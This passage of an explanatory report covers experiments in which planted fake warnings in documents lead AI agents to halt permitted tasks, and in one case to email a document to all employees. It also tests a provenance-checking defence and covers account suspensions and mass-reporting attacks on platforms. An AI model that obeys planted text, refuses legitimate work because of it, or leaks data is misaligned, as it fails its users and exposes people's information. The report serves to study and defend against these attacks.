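The cautious instructions were also extreme: they told the agent to look for any warning, hold or restriction and to stop if it found one, regardless of who had written it. An agent that obeyed a planted warning was therefore doing roughly what its operator had asked. The experiment shows that such instructions are dangerous, but more careful ones might do less harm.

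In other ways the test was easy for the agents. The fabricated hold was labeled as unverified and as coming from an unauthenticated outside inbox, details a real attacker would leave out. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed that the file's own records listed it as approved with no restrictions, but stopped anyway because it "treated the visible banner as authoritative".

The cautious instructions told agents to report the problem and ask for confirmation. A user who is watching can clear up a false warning in a minute, but if the agent runs overnight with no one there to confirm, the work doesn't get done.

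Xiao also tested whether agents react to alarming language more than to the facts. He described the same legal hold in two ways, once with capital letters and prohibitions and once as plain facts about a lawsuit and a subpoena. The agent was supposed to stop for both versions. On seven document tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped every time for the alarming version and never for the factual one. In one case it emailed the document to all employees.

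GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time for the alarming version and 48% for the factual one. Gemini 3 Flash stopped 43% and 14% of the time, respectively. The differences for both models could be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped equally often for both versions on publishing tasks. The alarming version also told the agent what not to do, so its clearer instructions may explain part of the effect. If the pattern is real, an attacker's alarming fake works better than a lawyer's factual note, and making agents more cautious in general won't fix that.

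### Checking a warning against the record

Under Xiao's defence, the agent checks a warning before obeying it. Each record carries a provenance label showing how far to trust its source, such as "official" or "external, unverified". When a warning comes only from an untrusted source, the agent looks for support in an official record, a verification tool or the content itself. It stops if it finds support or if the file contains private data. Otherwise, it continues.

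For example, suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier's invoice and reads a note in the PDF saying the supplier's account is frozen. It looks up the supplier in the company's own accounts system. If the system lists the supplier as active, the agent pays and mentions the note in its report. If the system shows a freeze, the agent stops.

The next table shows how many of the tasks with a false warning each model completed.

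| Tasks | Model | Original instructions | Cautious instructions | Checking the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 document tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| 15 document tasks | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| 15 document tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| 16 publishing tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| 16 publishing tasks | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 16 publishing tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

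The defence compares very well with the cautious instructions but much less well with the original ones. On publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash completed fewer tasks with the defence than with no added instructions. Agents may be more hesitant to publish, whatever the records contain, because publishing is hard to undo.

These samples are small. One publishing task accounts for about six percentage points, so Gemini 3 Flash's drop from 81% to 75% reflects a single task. Even a perfect score on 15 tasks is limited evidence, since an agent that fails one task in ten would still complete all 15 about a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

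A more serious limit is that Xiao supplied the provenance labels, which were correct apart from the deliberate forgeries. A real system has to determine where each piece of text came from. That is easy for a web page the agent has just fetched, but harder for a paragraph that an employee copied from an outside email into an internal report, because the system may give it the employee's "official" label.

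Forged labels did little damage in the document tasks. When Xiao falsely marked the warning as official, DeepSeek V4 Pro still never stopped, GPT-5.4 stopped slightly less often, and Gemini 3 Flash stopped in one task instead of none. The agents could still check the approval records, which he had not changed. When he changed those too, all three models stopped at least 93% of the time, which was correct because the records now forbade the action. An attacker who can edit a company's approval records can do far worse than delay a report, but the defence still protects against the many more people who can only send the company a document.

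An agent that has learned to discount warnings might also ignore a true one. Xiao tested this on seven publishing tasks, using files that contained invented medical details and identity numbers. Checking the warning reduced leaks from four to one for Gemini 3 Flash and from three to two for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but raised them from two to three for GPT-5.4. Seven tasks are too few to show whether the defence makes leaks more or less likely. Agents that handle private data need a separate safeguard, such as software that blocks identity numbers from leaving the company.

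In 12 of the 63 original pairs, the planted text never reached the agent. The retail ordering system, for instance, accepted only fixed fields such as product and quantity and discarded everything else. If an agent needs only a few facts from a supplier's form, passing it only those facts blocks this route completely.

### Could planted text get an account suspended?

There seems to be no documented case of planted text leading an AI provider to suspend a user's account, but it is plausible. In the Wikipedia incident, text that someone else had planted appeared in the agent's logs as usage policy violations. A provider that counted such violations without checking where the text came from could punish the victim, much as platforms have banned people for what intruders posted from their accounts.

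The closest reported suspension involves a user's own text. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a programmer describes using one Claude session to write an instruction file for another. The file filled up with commands in capital letters, and then Anthropic disabled his €220-a-month account. He guesses that a filter classified the commands as an attack, but Anthropic refunded him without explaining the ban or answering his appeal. If he is right, planting a file full of similar commands might get someone else's account disabled.

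In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found that the name of a rival product in a project's change history could trigger refusals or extra charges. Anthropic had been trying to detect customers who used their subscriptions with other companies' software. Thariq, an Anthropic employee who posts on Hacker News as trq_, called the behaviour a bug and promised everyone affected a full refund and extra credit. Users quickly realised that maintainers hostile to AI could plant the name in their projects, but there is no evidence that anyone had.

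A suspension can also affect people who had nothing to do with the violation. In Hacker News' *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer claims that Anthropic suspended a whole organisation without saying why, and fears that one careless or malicious employee could get everyone suspended. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, banned users can still log in to reach an appeal form. An appeal is more likely to succeed if the user can show which page or file the agent was reading, so agent software should save a copy of everything it fetches, with the address and time.

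Providers could reduce the danger by treating text the user typed differently from text the agent fetched. If fetched text were completely exempt, some users would put a forbidden request in a file and ask the agent to read it. The provider can therefore refuse forbidden requests from either source, but count those in fetched text towards a suspension only after someone confirms that the user wrote the text or asked the agent to act on it.

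## Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

When a platform suspends an account, the owner usually gets the same message whether fifty rivals reported her, a detector misread a picture or a reviewer made a mistake. Platforms protect people who report accounts by keeping their names secret, and the stated reason for a suspension is often no more specific than "account integrity". In the EU, a platform has to say when it acted on a legal notice, but a complaint that a post breaks the platform's own rules may not count as one.

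Even the platform's staff may not know what caused a removal. Suppose forty reports about a video arrive within an hour, a detector then scores it as a likely threat, and the software removes it. The log may record both signals but not which one led to the removal. Staff could test this by running the decision again without the reports. If the software still removes the video, the reports made no difference, unless they were the reason the detector checked it.

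### The No Kings suspension

Meta suspended the anti-Trump No Kings Coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 pm Eastern time on 17 October 2026, during nearly 3,000 events to promote early voting in the midterm elections. The coalition wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the page became visible again at 3:03 pm but its administrators couldn't get in until 5:41 pm (No Kings Coalition, 2026).

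Meta first blamed the suspension of the No Kings Instagram account on unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the coalition replied it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed a Claude AI tool. The tool had been reading Instagram pages in bursts at about four times the normal rate, so Meta's security system classified it as a bot, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). About an hour after the suspension, an automated review found it was a mistake.

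The second explanation fits the known facts better than the first. A tool that only reads doesn't add posts, so the coalition's objection doesn't apply to it. Organisers also had a reason to use an AI tool that day, since nobody could have read every post about thousands of events. But all the evidence for this explanation comes from Meta. A fourfold increase also seems modest for a protest movement on its busiest day, and Meta didn't say what it was comparing the rate with.

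Stone didn't say who was running the tool either. If the tool was logged in as No Kings, it belonged to the coalition or to an intruder. If Meta suspended No Kings because a stranger's tool was reading its page, anyone could get a rival suspended by sending a bot to read the rival's posts. The first possibility is much more likely, because Meta said the account's own reading activity triggered the suspension.

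Two other claims are harder to explain with a single tool. The coalition says that #NoKings stopped showing posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. In the opinion column *‘No Kings’ Means You, Too, Mark Zuckerberg*, retired FBI official Figliuzzi (2026) says that several organisers' pages also went down. If both claims are true, the organisers may have been using the same tool, or Meta's software may have suspended accounts it had flagged as linked. The hashtag could have failed because of heavy traffic.

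Some critics suspect political pressure, and the suspicion has some basis, because in 2025 Meta removed a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department asked it to. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, and Meta didn't answer that question. Five Democratic senators have demanded records of any such contacts, but their letter doesn't establish that the administration directed the shutdown, as IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026) points out.

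There is no public evidence of mass reporting in this case. None of the eight questions in the coalition's letter is about how many users had reported the account, but the coalition did ask for Meta's enforcement logs, which should show this.

Outsiders could test Meta's explanation in several ways.

| Question | Who could check | What would support Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Was a Claude tool using the account? | The coalition, from its login history and list of connected apps | A connected tool that was active shortly before 1:30 pm |
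| What triggered the suspension? | A court or independent auditor with access to Meta's logs | A jump in reading, with no surge of reports before it |
| Did officials ask for it? | CREW (2026), a watchdog group that has requested government records | No request about the account, though a phone call might leave no record |
| Did Meta restrict the hashtag? | Researchers who collect users' screenshots and Meta's fault records | Other busy hashtags failed at the same time |
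| Would the same behaviour suspend another account? | Testers working with Meta's permission | Test accounts that read at the same rate are suspended too |

The coalition can make the first check without Meta's help. If it finds no such tool and no sign of an intruder, Meta's explanation becomes much less plausible.

Official pressure may produce some of the other answers. *AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* (Nguyen, 2026) announced a letter to Meta from Oregon's attorney general and 13 others. The senators wanted answers by 29 October, but Meta doesn't appear to have published any.

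Meta's cross-check programme would have helped whether the cause was an attack or a mistake. Under the programme, Meta designates important accounts, and a person reviews any serious penalty against them before it takes effect. The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why Meta had not included No Kings.

### LGBTQ and reproductive-health accounts

The No Kings case concerns one account on one afternoon. A dispute over many accounts raises another problem because the accounts may not all have gone down for the same reason.

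*Hey Meta*, a petition by All Out, GLAAD and Repro Uncensored, says Meta has wrongly suspended hundreds of LGBTQ accounts around the world. It mentions bars and performance venues in Los Angeles and San Francisco, small businesses in New York, Austin and Las Vegas, and similar waves of suspensions in Toronto, London, Amsterdam, Australia and Brazil. In October alone, Meta twice suspended an account that supports LGBTQ people in Turkey. The petition says reproductive-health organisations have also lost accounts. Free Press' *Tell Meta*, a separate petition, cites reproductive-rights advocates who say Meta took down their accounts without warning.

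All Out blames automated enforcement and coordinated mass reporting by anti-LGBTQ groups. In its petition, it presents the mass reporting as a fact but doesn't name a group or give any report counts. It also asks for an independent investigation of how much the reporting mattered, which is sensible because only Meta has the logs.

Meta's claim that its newer models make fewer mistakes than people doesn't answer the campaigners, because they could still make more mistakes about LGBTQ accounts. At least five explanations remain possible:

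- Hostile groups reported the accounts in large numbers.
- A detector misreads certain material, for example by treating advice about abortion pills as drug dealing.
- Meta correctly applied a strict rule, such as a ban on nudity that also covers a nightclub's posters.
- Meta suspended some accounts only because they were linked to others.
- Wrongful suspensions rose for everyone, and campaigners noticed the ones in their own communities.

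A count of wrongly suspended LGBTQ accounts has to be compared with the number that evenly spread mistakes would produce. Suppose one account in 500 belongs to an LGBTQ venue, group or advocate. If Meta wrongly suspended 500,000 accounts in a year, evenly spread mistakes would hit about 1,000 of these accounts, so hundreds of cases would be no sign of special treatment. If Meta wrongly suspended only 50,000, such mistakes would hit about 100, and hundreds of cases would be strong evidence that something was affecting LGBTQ accounts in particular.

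The geographical spread is weak evidence for a software cause, because a change to a detector can affect every country at once, whereas a local grudge can't. But an international campaign of false reports could produce the same pattern. The causes can also combine, as when false reports send harmless posts to a detector that is bad at judging them.

Repro Uncensored and several Dutch LGBTQ organisations are challenging Meta in the Netherlands over what they consider discriminatory removals. They could show that Meta treated LGBTQ accounts worse without proving that anyone had filed false reports. If the case makes Meta disclose its records, those records might also reveal whether anyone did.

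### Evidence that separates the explanations

Each kind of evidence that suggests an attack can also have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | What would suggest an attack | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Report logs | An account that rarely gets reports receives hundreds just before its suspension | One of its posts went viral and offended many people |
| Timing | The suspension comes soon after a threat or on the day of a product launch | Busy accounts trigger more detectors on busy days |
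| Overlap among reporters | The same accounts reported several of one group's enemies | The reporters belong to a community that all these people harass |
| Boasts or ransom demands | Someone announces the suspension beforehand or offers to reverse it for money | People take credit for suspensions they didn't cause, and scammers look for anyone who has lost an account |
| Replacement accounts | A new account goes down even though its posts are completely different | The platform treats the new account as an attempt to evade the ban |
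| Similar accounts | Accounts with the same kind of posts stay up if nobody reports them | Attackers chose the accounts with the riskiest posts |

When a group claims credit for a suspension only after it happens, the claim is weak evidence of an attack. If a group publishes a list of 1,000 targets, and ordinary mistakes suspend 2% of such accounts each year, the group could claim 20 suspensions in a year without having caused any. A threat that names one account and one day is much stronger evidence if the suspension follows, since the chance that an ordinary mistake would hit that account on that day is about 1 in 18,000.

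Comparing reported accounts with similar unreported ones can show how many suspensions the reports caused. If a platform suspends 36 of 300 reported accounts (12%) and 6 of 300 similar unreported accounts (2%), the reports probably caused about 30 of the 36 suspensions, although the comparison doesn't identify which 30. The comparison would exaggerate the reports' effect if the reported accounts had posted riskier material, so researchers should check whether the two groups had similar suspension rates before the reports began.

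Comparing two accounts can prove little, as the dispute over Brazil's presidential election shows. President Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace cites a Folha de S. Paulo report on internal messages in which Meta employees admitted that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. Meta blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined this explanation.

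A faulty fraud detector could hit one campaign harder because its advertisements looked different, even if nobody intended it. Bolsonaro's campaign also later complained of unfair treatment. The court also ordered Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. That explanation could be more informative. Testers could give the tool pairs of posts that differ only in the candidate's name and see whether its decisions changed. According to the prosecutor's office, Meta did not fully comply with the court's rulings.

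### How to test the defences

A platform can learn whether an attack would work by staging one itself, without having to solve old cases. In a staged attack, it knows exactly who sent the false signal and when.

To stage a test with false reports, testers recruit volunteers, sort their accounts into similar pairs and file false reports against one randomly chosen account in each pair. Any difference in removals between the reported and unreported accounts must come from the reports or from chance. The testers can vary the number of reporters, the accusation and whether the reports come from connected accounts. Moderators shouldn't know which reports are part of the test.

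Outsiders need the platform's permission to file test reports, because false reports break its rules and waste reviewers' time. The platform should keep the test reports out of its training data, guarantee to restore every affected account, and exclude accusations that might reach the police. University of Michigan researchers showed that staged complaints can be informative when they reported 50 invented images on X, although they were testing whether a platform would remove abusive material.

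Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If 150 staged attacks cause no removals, the true success rate could still be as high as 2% (roughly 3 ÷ 150, at 95% confidence). At that rate, attackers who make thousands of attempts would still cause many removals.

**False-positive attacks in a closed copy.** The platform can test altered pictures on a separate copy of its system, with a list of ordinary pictures standing in for banned ones. Testing on the live service could harm real users and teach attackers what works. Some testers should have only what an outsider can see, while others should get a copy of the detector to show what attackers could do if it leaked. All of them should know about any new defence and be free to adapt to it, since real attackers will. The copy also needs to include penalties, reviews and appeals, because a fault that came after the reviewers' decisions prolonged Discord's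 wrongful bans.

Both kinds of test should include honest reports, as well as real violations or safe substitutes for them. Otherwise, a platform could get a perfect score by ignoring every report and switching off its detectors. The next table shows invented results for a platform that stages 200 attacks before introducing a defence and 200 afterwards.

| Measure | Before the defence | After the defence |
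|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 30 of 200 (15%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Average time to restoration | 48 hours | 12 hours |
| Average time offline per attack | 7.2 hours | About 22 minutes |
| Attacker's cost per attempt | $40 | $60 |
| Attacker's cost per successful removal | $267 | $2,000 |
| Real violations removed within a day | 94% | 90% |

The cost per successful removal is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Someone who charges clients $1,000 per removal would make money before the defence but lose money after it. The defence also leaves some violations up longer, which affects whether it is worthwhile. A drop of four percentage points might be acceptable for spam but not for threats.

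Platforms also need to define restoration carefully. In the No Kings case, the public could see the page again after about an hour and a half, but the coalition could not post again for more than four hours.

According to Wallace, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated and crowdsourced systems work or are tested. It called relying mainly on these systems during an election "an untested proposition".

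### What public data can show about scale

Published figures can show how many posts and accounts a platform acts on, how often software decides alone and how many appeals succeed. A sudden rise in successful appeals in one country or category may be worth investigating, even though the share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure the overall error rate. These figures can't show how many attacks occurred, because a platform records a removal caused by false reports the same way as any other.

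Attacks would also be hard to spot among so many decisions. The EU's database held 3.8 billion entries for one six-month period. If false signals caused 100,000 wrongful removals in that time, those removals would make up about 1 entry in 38,000. The entries leave out users' personal data, so researchers can't tell whether twenty removals affected twenty people or one person. They also can't distinguish correct removals from wrongful ones that the platform never discovered.

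The Oversight Board complains that Meta often publishes measures of activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but has no public measures of how well its enforcement works or where it fails. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked for a framework to measure this, and Meta still hasn't set one up.

To estimate the scale of attacks, researchers would need records of individual reports, including the many that led to no action, because a list of successful attacks alone would not show how often attacks fail. Each record should include the time, the accusation, the outcome and a code for the reporter, so that researchers can find groups of connected reporters without learning their names. Researchers would also need the detector scores, the results of appeals, and a random sample of decisions for experts to judge again.

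These records are sensitive, since replacing names with codes may not hide who reported a post that few people could see. Platforms could keep the data on their own secure computers, let approved researchers run their analysis there, and release only totals. The DSA already lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, which could include organised false reporting. Researchers elsewhere mostly depend on what platforms choose to share or what courts make them disclose.
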